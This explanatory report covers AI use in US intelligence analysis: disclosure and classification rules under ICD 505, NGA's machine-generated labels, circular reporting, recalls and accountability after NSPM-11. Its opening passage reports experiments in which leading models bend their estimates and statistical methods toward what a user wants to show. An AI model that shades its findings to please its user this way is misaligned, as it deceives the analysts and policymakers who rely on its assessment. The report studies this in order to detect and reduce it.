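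They measured accuracy by how far a model's neutral estimates were from the truth in each department. For stability, they calculated how much of the estimate disappeared when the user wanted no effect:

(neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

A model that estimated a rise of 2 per cent when asked neutrally and 0.5 per cent under pressure would score 0.75, because its estimate shrank by three quarters. A model whose estimate did not change would score zero.

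The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily influenced by what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Requests to show a rise generally pushed estimates up, and some models also changed their statistical methods. The pattern was similar for the shops. Allen and Peterson suggest that capable models are more easily influenced because they can use more defensible methods to analyse the data and are better at inferring what the user wants.

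Allen and Peterson argue that a model can present a case generously without changing its estimate, in reply to the objection that "I want to show" is a request for advocacy and a helpful assistant should make the best case it can. Their argument is convincing for intelligence work, because the reader expects an assessment and will not know that somebody asked for a one-sided brief. A more serious limitation is that the task was statistical, with a clean table and a known answer rather than contradictory reports from informants. Developers have also released newer models since the experiment. The results don't support going back to weaker models, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to all three requests would count as perfectly stable.

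The main lesson for managers is that they can apply pressure without meaning to. A manager who writes "show that the build-up at the northern base is an exercise" may get the wanted answer on the first attempt and honestly believe that the model reached it independently. Unlike repeated rewording of the instructions, this leaves no rejected drafts that an inspector could find. The analyst may also believe that the model reached the answer independently, and it is harder to argue with a superior when a seemingly neutral machine supports their view.

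Allen and Peterson recommend asking the question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms and comparing the answers. A model might put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent when asked neutrally, 65 per cent when told to show that an attack is coming, and 15 per cent when told to show that it isn't. On the official scale, those are "unlikely", "likely" and "very unlikely", all from the same evidence. A supervisor who sees all three will know that the answer depends heavily on the wording. If the three answers agreed, that would be reassuring, though it wouldn't prove them right.

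### The debate in the CIA's journal

Practitioners have argued about these problems in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. Sceptical contributors worry most about misplaced confidence. Generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and a coherent explanation can make people believe they understand something when they don't. This false understanding spreads when they share the result with colleagues. The sceptics also think a model influences analysis well before anyone reads its conclusions, by suggesting how to frame the problem and which options to consider. A reviewer who checks only the final text would miss that influence.

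The experiments support the concern about fluent prose, but they don't show that analysts are helpless against it. Some of the sceptics' proposed remedies are fairly modest. Analysts would mark what the model contributed and disclose the prompts, managers would protect dissent, and agencies would investigate when AI contributed to a wrong assessment.

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings, so they delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. On that view, an analyst who hands work to a model is delegating part of it a second time, possibly without the policymaker's knowledge.

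How much an analyst should delegate to a language model depends partly on how easy the result is to check. Translating a paragraph is a good task to delegate if a colleague can verify the translation. Finding relevant messages is only partly suitable, because it is hard to check whether the model missed any. Deciding what a foreign president intends is a poor task to delegate, since there may be nothing to check the answer against until the president acts. A policymaker can also ask an analyst to explain a judgment, and an analyst who delegated it can only repeat the model's explanation.

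Two other contributors disagree about the pace of change. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, argues that systems that reward speed and easily readable results gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. If so, an agency could count its mistakes every month and still miss the decline for years. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees failing to change as the greater danger and warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices. Both could be right, since adopting AI carelessly can weaken an agency's understanding, and producing reports too slowly can drive away its readers.

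### Unaided analysts also make mistakes

A fair test of AI-assisted analysis has to compare it with what people produce alone, which is far from perfect. Allen and Peterson describe an earlier study in which 29 teams of qualified researchers analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no effect, so the estimates ran from a slight decrease in the odds to a nearly threefold increase. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the differences, which came largely from how each team set up the problem. People's own framing of questions is therefore inconsistent, which is relevant to the criticism that AI influences framing.

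The U.S. Army War College's War Room published a blunter version of this reply, calling the superiority of human intuition a dangerous assumption that the facts do not justify. This fairly challenges any rule that treats a person's approval as a guarantee. It doesn't follow that the machine should decide, because the experiments on automation bias study people and machines working together, and a person who defers to a model contributes very little intuition.

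AI can also expose weak human reasoning. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief, argues that finished reports leave out much of the analyst's most important work, including the hypotheses considered and the biases weighed in each source. It suggests that analysts could use AI tools to record each step quickly enough to leave a searchable log that others can audit. A supervisor could then see, for example, that an analyst dismissed the possibility of a military exercise after reading one report. But the log is useful only if it records what the analyst thought at the time. A model could just as easily write a tidy account of rejected alternatives after the decision, and the supervisor might find it persuasive.

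The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" could also catch analysts' errors when they check drafts. An analyst who has followed a country for ten years may not notice that "they always do this in May" is an assumption. Flagging that sentence as needing a source would improve the report, even if the program's other comments were useless.

### Loss of skill

Expert review works only if agencies keep training new experts. Junior analysts learn partly by writing bad drafts and defending them to more experienced colleagues. If a model writes the drafts, junior analysts may get less of this practice before they become the supervisors in ten years.

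An article in Just Security applies this worry to the whole national-security workforce. It warns of a future in which staff use some skills only when the stakes are high, and cites a study suggesting that continuous exposure to AI might reduce the skill of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. The study is relevant because endoscopists, like analysts, search through many normal images for a rare sign of danger. But endoscopists get clearer feedback on whether they were right than most intelligence analysts do, so any effect on analysts may differ in size.

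SOFX's *Researchers Say AI Triggers Cognitive Surrender* describes similar evidence from an experiment in which people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google Search or unaided, and later rewrote one of them. Those who had used ChatGPT and then had to rewrite without it remembered little of what they had written. Those who had first worked unaided and then used ChatGPT performed well, and their brain activity was much higher. Brain activity is only an indirect measure of analytic skill, and rewriting an essay differs from writing an intelligence assessment. The poor memory is more worrying, because analysts have to answer questions about their reports.

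DGI's *The Possible Cost of GEOINT Analysts Using LLMs*, by a veteran analyst of satellite images and maps, reports that people who wrote with a language model felt less connected to the ideas they submitted. An analyst who feels that way may defend a judgment badly or not notice when it stops being true. The writer found a model valuable for organising and refining the article, but credits decades of experience for being comfortable using one that way. An agency might reasonably let senior analysts use drafting tools freely while requiring new analysts to write a certain number of assessments without them.

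### Working methods compared

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the most important dangers come from friction between people and machines working together. The order in which people and machines do the work therefore deserves as much attention as the choice of model.

The fastest method is to have the model write a draft and an analyst correct it. This also leaves the analyst most exposed to automation bias, because they see the model's answer first. That risk may be acceptable for a summary of public news, but it probably isn't for a judgment about an attack.

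Analysts can instead write down their own judgment before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Psychologists call it a cognitive forcing function, because it forces people to think before they can defer. Suppose an analyst answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 74 per cent of the questions, and only about 3 per cent of those shared answers will be wrong. They will disagree on the other 26 per cent, so the analyst knows which questions to recheck. If further work settles four in five disagreements correctly, about 7 per cent of all the answers will be wrong. An analyst who simply adopted the model's answers would be wrong 10 per cent of the time and would have no list of doubtful cases.

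Having analysts make their own judgment before they see the model's answer helps less if they and the model make the same mistakes, for example because both relied on the same lying informant. Judging first also takes time, and some analysts will write "roughly even chance" just to get to the model's answer. A supervisor could discourage this by keeping the first judgments and comparing them with what happened.

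A third option is for the analyst to write the whole draft and use the model only as a critic, as with the software IARPA is developing in its REASON programme. The analyst then keeps practising analysis and retains ownership of the draft. A bad suggestion also does less damage because the analyst can compare it with an existing argument. However, this approach saves little drafting time, and agencies often buy models to save that time.

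None of these methods works for every item in a batch of 50,000 messages, because nobody can judge them all before seeing the model's labels. But the experts who label a gold-standard sample to check the model can work without seeing them. Otherwise, they may copy some of the model's errors into the sample, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

An agency can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the drafts they check and removing them before release. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. As in tests of an automatic checker, the planted errors should resemble those the model makes, and some should be omissions, such as a missing report on runway repairs. Repeating the test at the end of a long shift and after a change of model would show whether reviewers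 catch fewer errors when they are tired or when the model is better.

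## Labelling, classifying and sharing AI output across agencies

Readers at another agency can't tell whether a model wrote the first draft of a report, or how carefully reviewers checked it, unless the agency that releases it tells them. ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, requires some disclosure. It also governs how agencies classify a model's output, which determines who may read it.

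### The duty to tell recipients

Under ICD 505, agencies must inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when they receive data that the intelligence community's AI "produced or substantially influenced". Agencies may leave the notice out if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. For example, a notice on a translated intercept might reveal that software can now translate a dialect that an armed group considers safe. The exception is reasonable, but the rule doesn't name anyone who must approve its use. The exception also means that a reader who sees no notice can't tell whether the agency used no AI or chose to omit the notice.

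The directive also leaves "substantially influenced" undefined. A report that a model drafted and an analyst corrected, like the one on the airbase, surely qualifies. The term is harder to apply to a report that an analyst wrote alone after a model picked which 300 of 50,000 messages to read. That model may have influenced the conclusion more than one that only polished the prose. Agencies that label only machine-written text will miss this influence, but if they label everything that has passed through a translation or search program, nearly every report will carry the notice and readers will probably ignore it.

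Some AI falls almost entirely outside ICD 505, including free public tools that an agency has not modified and uses on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who takes background from a free chatbot therefore doesn't have to disclose it under the directive. The separate citation rules for open-source material may still require disclosure in some of these cases. They cover both models that generate material and models that sort it, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*.

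NSPM-11 has made the future of ICD 505 less certain. Avril Haines, then DNI, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, partly to carry out an earlier presidential memorandum, NSM-25. The White House has since rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and told agencies to update their policies. But the directive's rules on disclosure and classification presumably still apply, because they don't depend on NSM-25 and the Federation of American Scientists' list of publicly disclosed ODNI directives shows no replacement for ICD 505.

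### NGA's "machine-generated" label

The best-known label comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps. In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then its director, said that NGA labels products that no person has worked on "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth thought no other American intelligence agency did this routinely. He wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know how NGA had made a product, so they could ask further questions.

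NGA would not release a picture of the label, but Whitworth described a grid that shows which steps a machine carried out. The steps include dissemination and exploitation, which means extracting information from an image, such as the number of aircraft on a runway. People may therefore have done some of the work on a labelled product, although Whitworth also called the products "100 percent machine-generated".

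Most of these products probably come from image-recognition software, not language models. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mainly describes programs that find and identify objects in pictures and video, and links to news that the agency is preparing to introduce generative AI. A language model's summary would need the same kind of label if it were sent out without a person reading it first.

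Suppose a commander receives an image captioned "forty aircraft" and labelled as a machine count. The commander can't learn from the label which model counted them, how often it mistakes decoys for aircraft, or whether anyone tested it on snow-covered runways. Even a low error rate matters at NGA's scale. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of millions of detections a day. If 1 per cent were wrong, every million would include 10,000 errors with the same label as the correct detections.

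Telling the commander how well the model was tested might help more than labelling its output "machine-generated". In the West Point experiment, cadets responded to how well tested an adviser was but cared little whether it was human or AI. NGA has started to accredit models and has developed criteria for a "model card", a standard description of a model. By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them developed by another intelligence agency. If the label linked to the card, and the card gave error rates under different conditions, the commander could judge how far to trust the count.

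The label may also get lost. Whitworth said that NGA Maven, the agency's system for finding objects in images, had 20,000 active users, who used it through more than 35 tools belonging to the military services and commands. NGA has not said whether detections keep their label in those tools. An analyst who writes "forty aircraft" in an assessment also has to add a note, or the next reader won't know that a machine counted them.

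It is unclear whether NGA still uses the label under its current director, Michelle Bredenkamp. She said in a May 2026 speech that people would remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Under that standard, NGA could release less important products automatically.

### How agencies classify a model's output

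The classification of AI output depends on whether the model could reasonably reveal or recreate secret data it has processed. Under ODNI's directive, each agency's chief AI officer, who oversees its use of AI, decides this for every model. If the model could, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive markings of all the data it has processed, unless established classification guidance justifies something else. Otherwise, staff classify the output as they would similar material made without AI.

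For example, an agency might want to send an army unit a summary of three public news articles about runway repairs at the northern base. The unit can read material up to Secret.

| How the agency prepared the model | Could it reveal secret data? | Default marking of the summary | Can the unit read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained it on Secret reports and one Top Secret file about an informant | Yes | Top Secret, with the file's restrictions | No |
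| Trained it on Secret reports only | Yes | Secret | Yes |
| Used no agency files in training, and the system stores nothing between questions | No | Unclassified | Yes |

A single file about an informant can therefore make a summary of public news Top Secret, even if the summary doesn't mention the informant. If the agency's classification guide treats published facts about runways as unclassified, an analyst could lower the marking, but would first have to check every sentence against the news articles to make sure that nothing came from the informant's file. This is easy for one paragraph but impractical for a table of 50,000 rows.

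The more documents an agency uses for training, the harder the output becomes to share. Suppose one document in 10,000 carries a mark that forbids passing it on without its originator's permission. If the agency trains a model on 10,000 documents chosen at random, the chance that at least one has this mark is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

With 50,000 documents, the chance is more than 99 per cent. Other agencies would probably most want to use the models with the broadest knowledge, but the default rule restricts those models' output the most.

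The argument for such a strict rule is that readers may not recognise a leak. If the summary adds that the repairs will finish on Thursday, an analyst who has never read the informant's file can't know that only the informant had that date. Testing can't rule out leaks. If testers try 10,000 prompts and find no leaks, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the model leaks on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts.

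Agencies may also disagree about whether the same model could reveal secrets. ICD 505 directs the intelligence community's chief AI officer to develop guidelines for judging this and to reconcile conflicting decisions. Until that happens, one agency could release a summary as Unclassified while another marks an almost identical one Top Secret.

Retrieval avoids much of the problem if the system stores nothing between questions. A summary of two news articles and one Secret report would then normally be Secret, just as if a person had written it. However, ICD 505 also tells officials to consider compilation, where harmless facts become sensitive in combination. Unclassified documents can therefore produce classified output. For example, a model could combine a thousand public shipping records and show which port a navy secretly uses.

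### Handling marks and traceability

Documents also carry handling marks, which restrict what readers may do with them, such as giving them to a foreign partner. ICD 505 requires AI systems to carry these restrictions forward "as appropriate and feasible". Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". Both phrases give agencies wide discretion to do less.

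Suppose a model condenses five reports into ten sentences, and two of the sentences depend on a report that foreign partners aren't allowed to see. If the program has recorded the sources of each sentence, the agency can remove those two and give the other eight to British colleagues. If it has recorded only the five reports used for the whole summary, the agency has to withhold all ten. Recording the sources of each sentence therefore makes a summary easier to share as well as to check.

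American agencies write "tearline" versions of reports, which leave out sensitive details so that more people can read them. A language model could write these quickly. But if the agency trained the model on secret files and the model could reveal them, the tearline version would also start with the most restrictive marking, and a person would have to justify lowering it.

### The duty to make intelligence discoverable

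Another directive, ICD 501, gives agencies a "responsibility to provide" (ODNI, *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community*, 2009). They must make the information they collect and the analysis they produce discoverable by cleared staff at other agencies who need it for their work. Discovery means learning that a report exists, but not necessarily reading it. A search might show only a title, a date and instructions for requesting the text.

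A request for a report goes to a steward, a senior official at the agency that holds it. The steward must normally accept that the requester needs the report, and must weigh the risk of sharing it against the risk that colleagues will reach a wrong judgment without it. A steward who refuses must explain why in writing. The requester can then ask for a formal review under ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), and the DNI can settle disputes the two agencies can't resolve. An agency head may also hide a report's existence, pending the DNI's decision, if revealing it would endanger a source.

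This system tries to balance the duty to share intelligence with the duty to protect sources. *Information Sharing*, a chapter from a presidential commission's report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, says these duties are often in tension and recommends managing the risk of both. ICD 505 extends the "responsibility to provide" to the data that agencies let AI use and the output it produces.

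It is unclear how much of that output agencies should list. If 5,000 analysts each generated ten summaries a day and agencies listed them all, searchers would face 50,000 new entries daily, many of them about the same documents. But if agencies listed only finished assessments, analysts elsewhere would not find a batch table that a unit had spent weeks building and checking. A sensible compromise would be to list any output that an analyst has checked or relied on. This would fit the open-source standard, under which, according to MeriTalk, agencies should minimise sharing "unevaluated" data.

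ICD 501 also makes analysts responsible for requesting relevant reports they have discovered, and a search model could easily undermine this. Suppose the model finds eight reports on the airbase but can't open one, on runway repairs, without a steward's permission. If its summary doesn't mention that report, the analyst has no reason to request it. The system should therefore list any reports it found but could not open.

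### Circular reporting in numbers

Wider sharing increases the danger of circular reporting, because one document can reach an analyst by several routes. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the air force has cancelled leave. A report of the cancellation is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The first report therefore multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A second report should multiply them by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, only if it is independent of the first.

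Now suppose both reports are summaries that the same model made of the same informant's statement. Once the first exists, the second is just as likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so the chance that the claim is true stays at 50 per cent. An analyst who received five such summaries and treated them as independent would put it at 99.6 per cent.

A second model's summary of the informant's statement makes it less likely that the first model misread the text, but gives no further evidence of whether the informant lied. It might multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 1.2, raising the chance from 50 to about 55 per cent.

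Language models make it harder to recognise when two reports repeat the same information. A copied paragraph has the same wording in both places, but a model may write "leave suspended" in one summary and "no holidays for pilots" in another. Even without AI, agencies have made weak evidence look broader than it was. The American estimate on Iraq in October 2002 attributed its judgment on mobile biological weapons facilities to several sources. One of them, a fabricator known as Curveball, had supplied about 100 detailed reports on the subject, while two of the others had supplied one each.

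The remedy is to count original documents instead of reports, which requires a record linking each summary to its originals. ODNI's rule that analysts should cite the most original usable source also helps. Neither works well for what a model has learned in training. Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA was starting to train commercial models on its own past reporting. Such a model could repeat an old NGA judgment in new words with no document attached, and an analyst could mistake it for a second opinion.

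### The exchanges ordered by NSPM-11

Agencies may soon share models as well as reports. Section 4(f) of the White House memorandum gave the DNI, the secretaries of war and energy and the director of the NSA 120 days to "initiate joint AI data and model exchanges". The exchanges must support tasks common to many agencies, and staff must be able to reach them from several enclaves, which are separately protected parts of government networks.

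The deadline was 3 October 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that the exchanges existed. They may be running in secret, or the order to "initiate" them may have required only that planning begin. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the whole memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

The closest public example is NGA, which says it shares data, models and detections with partners for use in their own tools. Whitworth said that NGA Maven operated at three levels of security. An exchange could save other agencies from labelling the same images or training similar models. It could also let them reuse each other's tests, as NGA may have done when it accredited another agency's model.

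Classification will limit what an exchange can offer. ICD 505 requires agencies to keep a model on a network approved for any data it could reveal, so if a model could reproduce Top Secret files, they can't copy it to a Secret network. They would have to offer a second version, trained without those files, which might perform worse. Users would also depend on the agency that maintains a shared model. ICD 505 requires at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously harm another agency's work, but the notice goes to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who passes it on as appropriate.

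A successful exchange could also make agencies' reports less independent. If three agencies used the same model to translate different intercepts, all three translations could mistranslate "training" as "leave". An analyst who traced the reports to their sources would find three different intercepts, so the analyst would also need to know which model each agency had used.

### Corrections that don't arrive

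ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) lets agencies revise a report they have already shared if an error doesn't invalidate it. They issue a substantive recall if they have serious doubts about the information, the source or the judgments. They issue an administrative recall for technical, legal or policy problems, such as a wrong classification or a named American. A separate type of recall covers compliance with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which regulates some kinds of surveillance.

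All these recalls work by notifying a product's recipients, who may not include everyone who has read a summary of it. Suppose one agency's report goes into a second agency's AI summary, then a third agency's weekly digest, and finally a minister's briefing. If each office has an 80 per cent chance of passing the recall on to the next, it reaches the minister only about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). A minister who had put the chance of cancelled leave at 80 per cent, because of two independent reports, should go back to 50 per cent when the source of one withdraws it, but will stay at 80 per cent if the notice doesn't arrive.

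The Iraq case shows how badly labelling can fail even without AI. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that a second source on the mobile facilities was a fabricator. It didn't recall the source's reports or attach the warning to them, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which reports it concerned. The false claims reappeared in the October estimate and in the speech Colin Powell, the secretary of state, gave to the United Nations in February 2003. A defence intelligence official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to prepare the speech but didn't realise that the claims came from that source.

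When an agency recalls a report it has shared, AI summaries of that report must be found too, and what agencies should do with each one depends on the reason for the recall. If the report named an American it should not have named, a summary without the name may be fine. If the informant lied, the summary is unreliable even if it never mentions the informant. Finding these summaries requires every agency that handled the report or its summaries to have kept records of what each model used.

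Such records can't remove a report from a model already trained on it, so the false claim may reappear in later answers without a citation. The surest solution is to retrain the model without the report, and any agency that received a copy of the model through an exchange would have to replace it too.

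## Who is responsible inside the agencies

Someone has to decide when a faulty model needs retraining and answer for the reports it has already spoiled. ODNI's directive on AI, ICD 505, divides such duties among a system's users, each agency's head and chief AI officer, the intelligence community's chief AI officer, and ODNI's privacy officer. While officials were still drafting the directive, the community's AI chief, John Beieler, told The Washington Times (2024) that the rules were meant to last regardless of who was in charge. Avril Haines signed it three days before a new president took office, and in June 2026 that president rescinded a memorandum on which parts of the directive depend.

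### Duties under ICD 505

Analysts and other users remain accountable for any analysis or decision they base on AI. They must know what each system is for and use it only for that purpose. They must also be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate, which requires enough time to check them.

The agency's chief AI officer does much of the supervision. The officer oversees each system until the agency stops using it, receives reports of misuse and decides whether a model could reveal secrets. The officer must also approve in advance any deliberate attack on the agency's own AI, such as testing whether someone can trick a model into leaking a file.

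The agency head appoints that officer and is responsible for audits, tests, staff training and a process for approving each system for a particular use. Approval to translate foreign news, for example, should not cover estimating a general's intentions.

ICD 505 makes the community's chief AI officer, whom the DNI appoints, "the accountable official for the implementation of this Directive". This officer writes guidance that agencies must follow, chairs a council of their chief AI officers, and can add restrictions or minimum safety practices for all agencies. But the directive does not explicitly let the officer veto a particular model, and agencies have to report their general progress only when the officer asks.

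ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer helps write the guidance and reports to the DNI on AI oversight at least once a year. Each agency must also consult its own privacy official about safeguards. If ODNI's officer thinks an agency is using a model to read too many Americans' messages, the officer can tell the DNI, but ICD 505 gives the officer no power to stop the program. The directive also calls for separate guidance on using AI to analyse US-person information. If that guidance conflicts with the attorney general's existing rules for intelligence agencies, those rules prevail.

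### What agencies must record

ICD 505 requires several kinds of record, which reach different readers.

| Record | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse report | Improper use of AI | The agency's chief AI officer and oversight offices, and the community's chief AI officer "as appropriate" |
| Impact assessment | The effects of an AI system | ICD 505 names no recipient |
| Audit | Performance and compliance with the rules | The agency's own staff |
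| Registry entry | Each AI model an agency has | Other agencies, unless secrecy rules exempt the entry |
| Waiver | A decision to skip a minimum safety practice | The community's chief AI officer, then ODNI's privacy officer |

Agencies must tell users how to raise concerns, and must accept anonymous complaints "when appropriate". But the directive doesn't define misuse. The term surely covers an official who uses a model to search for a former partner's messages. It is less clear whether it covers a manager who rewords an instruction until the model gives the desired answer, although that could do more damage to an assessment.

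Each agency audits its own AI, and ICD 505 requires this only "periodically". Suppose a model translates 2,000 messages a day and an update raises its error rate from 1 to 2 per cent, adding 20 errors a day. If the agency audits once a year and the update comes at a random time, an audit will find the problem after six months on average. By then the model will have made about 3,650 extra errors. With monthly audits, it would make about 300. The directive also requires tests for unexpected changes in performance, but lets each agency decide how often to run them.

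The registry is meant to be a central inventory of the community's models. An agency that finds a fault in a model could use it to learn who else has the same model, if the entries record that. The community's chief AI officer decides what the entries contain. Agencies don't have to register their models until that officer has designated a registry, and it is unclear from public documents whether this has happened.

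An agency doesn't need ODNI's permission to waive a minimum safety practice, but it must report the waiver within three days of issuing or renewing it, unless the community's chief AI officer directs otherwise. Waivers can be renewed, which implies that they expire, but ICD 505 sets no maximum length. NSPM-11, by contrast, sets a one-year limit on exceptions that let an agency head keep a supplier that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies.

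### Tools outside the directive

Agencies are exempt from nearly all of these duties when they use unmodified free public AI lawfully. For example, an agency doesn't have to audit or register a free chatbot that an analyst asks about the history of an airbase. Only the community's risk management framework, the common set of restrictions and minimum practices, still applies. The exemption is sensible for looking up simple facts, but it also applies when an analyst asks a free chatbot for a judgment, such as whether a president is bluffing.

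Tests of a product that an agency may buy are also exempt, as long as nobody uses the product in the agency's operations. Without this exemption, an agency would have to register every model it tried, even briefly. But a trial can gradually turn into ordinary use. If an analyst copies one paragraph from a trial system into a real report, the exemption no longer applies, and ICD 505 doesn't specifically assign anyone to watch for that.

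A third exemption covers AI that a parent department provides, if staff don't use it for intelligence purposes and it isn't on the intelligence community's networks. Under this exemption, an employee of a defence intelligence agency could use a Pentagon chatbot to draft a holiday request, but not to assess a foreign air force.

### Tracing one wrong translation

Suppose an informant says that the air force may cancel training in May, and a model translates "training" as "leave". An analyst reports that the air force may cancel leave, and readers take this as a sign that the country is preparing for war. Two months later, a linguist at another agency reads the original and notices the mistake.

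The analyst should have noticed the mistranslation first, but an analyst who doesn't know the language can't, and ICD 505 doesn't require anyone to compare a translation with the original. Tests for changes in performance won't help if the model has always mistranslated the word. An audit might catch the mistake, but if only one message in 5,000 contains the word, a random sample of 500 messages will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

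The linguist now has to report the error to somebody. The procedures for reporting misuse don't fit, because nobody misused the model. Agencies must also have a process for handling inaccurate output and must tell users how to give feedback, but the linguist isn't a user of the other agency's model, and the directive doesn't explain how a reader at another agency should report an error. Even the analyst who wrote the report, who does have a way to give feedback, has no explicit duty to do so.

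Once the agency that runs the model learns of the error, it must respond and, "as needed", deal with performance outside what it expected. This requirement is weak because, if the agency adopted the model knowing that 2 per cent of its translations would be wrong, one more wrong translation is within expectations. The agency can revise or recall the report under ODNI's separate rules, but the model may still repeat the mistake.

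Other agencies may be using the same model, but the duty to give notice of harmful changes doesn't cover a fault that has always been there. The fault might be better reported through the procedures that the intelligence community's chief AI officer has to set up for sharing information about contractors' AI. These cover risks to safety, security and trustworthiness, which arguably include a mistranslation that suggests a war is coming.

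ICD 505 doesn't clearly establish who is responsible when a model's output is wrong. It assigns both the agency head and the chief AI officer to oversee AI throughout its use. Both also have duties for handling inaccurate output, judging whether a model could reveal secrets, and approving attacks on the agency's AI. This probably means that the officer does the work and the head answers for it, but the directive doesn't state this. It makes the analyst accountable for the analysis and requires each agency to create its own process "for identifying accountability" for inaccurate output, so an agency may find it convenient to hold the analyst responsible.

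There is a good argument for holding analysts accountable, since they can refuse to use a finding and would probably check less if they could blame the model. But the threat of blame can't make an analyst notice an error in a language they don't read. They may instead avoid the tool or keep quiet about its mistakes. It would be fairer for the analyst to answer for checks they could have made, and for whoever approved the model for that language to answer for its error rate. ICD 505 requires an approval process but doesn't require agencies to record who gave the approval.

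### What NSPM-11 changed

The memorandum that the president rescinded was the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Its accompanying framework, as EPIC describes it, banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. ICD 505 requires the intelligence community's own risk framework to include those bans and practices. It also directs agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with both documents.

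Section 3(f) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing that guidance. The rescinded guidance almost certainly includes the companion framework. It could also include ICD 505, because one of that directive's stated purposes is to advance NSM-25's goals.

But ICD 505 has probably survived. Under section 3(e), agencies are to update their policies after the replacement guidance appears, which would make little sense if the president had already abolished those policies. ODNI also kept ICD 505 on its list of directives after NSPM-11. And a presidential memorandum can't repeal the statute that ICD 505 cites among its authorities. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* summarises a law that requires the DNI to keep up-to-date rules on how the community buys, builds,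 uses and shares AI. The law doesn't protect every detail of ICD 505, but a director who withdrew the directive would presumably have to replace it.

ICD 505 is now out of date. ODNI has amended it to reflect the president's January 2025 orders against diversity programmes, but its rules on risk still refer throughout to NSM-25, which the president has rescinded. The intelligence community's web page *AI Ethics* also continued to list the old companion framework after the rescission, though this may only mean that nobody had updated the page.

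If ICD 505 still applies, its rules are affected to different degrees.

| Rule in ICD 505 | How it depends on NSM-25 | Effect of the rescission |
|---|---|---|
| Users answer for analysis that relies on AI | It doesn't | None |
| Misuse reports, audits and the registry | They don't | None |
| Impact assessments | They must be consistent with NSM-25, its framework and ODNI's privacy guidance | The duty remains, but only the privacy guidance still defines it |
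| The community's risk framework | It must include NSM-25's restrictions and minimum practices | Unclear |
| Waivers | They are exceptions to the minimum practices | Unclear |

Suppose that in July 2026 an agency wanted to run a new model on intercepts before finishing a test that the old framework required. Given this uncertainty, one lawyer might argue that the community had adopted the test as its own rule, so the agency still needed a waiver and had to report it within three days. Another might argue that the rule had lapsed with NSM-25, so the agency didn't need a waiver or have to report anything. Under the second interpretation, ODNI's privacy officer would not receive a waiver and might never hear of the decision. Free public tools would lose even more protection, because the risk framework is the only part of ICD 505 that covers them.

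Section 2(d) of NSPM-11, on accountability, forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It holds commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations are met at every level of command". The obligations concern rights and bias, so a head whose agency misread "training" as "leave" has probably not breached any of them. The section on assurance requires reliable systems and rigorous testing, but it assigns this to the "national security enterprise" as a whole and names no official responsible for failures.

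Small Wars Journal calls NSPM-11's commitments on civil liberties among the clearest in any American AI policy, but points out that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce them. Insurance Journal notes that it also leaves open how much human involvement agencies need when they use AI. Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has said that "only people can decide which is the right way to go", but that principle doesn't specify which AI findings a person has to check.

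### The replacement policies

NSPM-11 set deadlines of 3 September and 3 October 2026 (90 and 120 days) for a series of new documents and programmes, most of which affect intelligence agencies.

| Deadline | What was due | Who had to produce it | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | No published policy found |
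| 3 September | Classified annex | Not named | Secret, so unclear |
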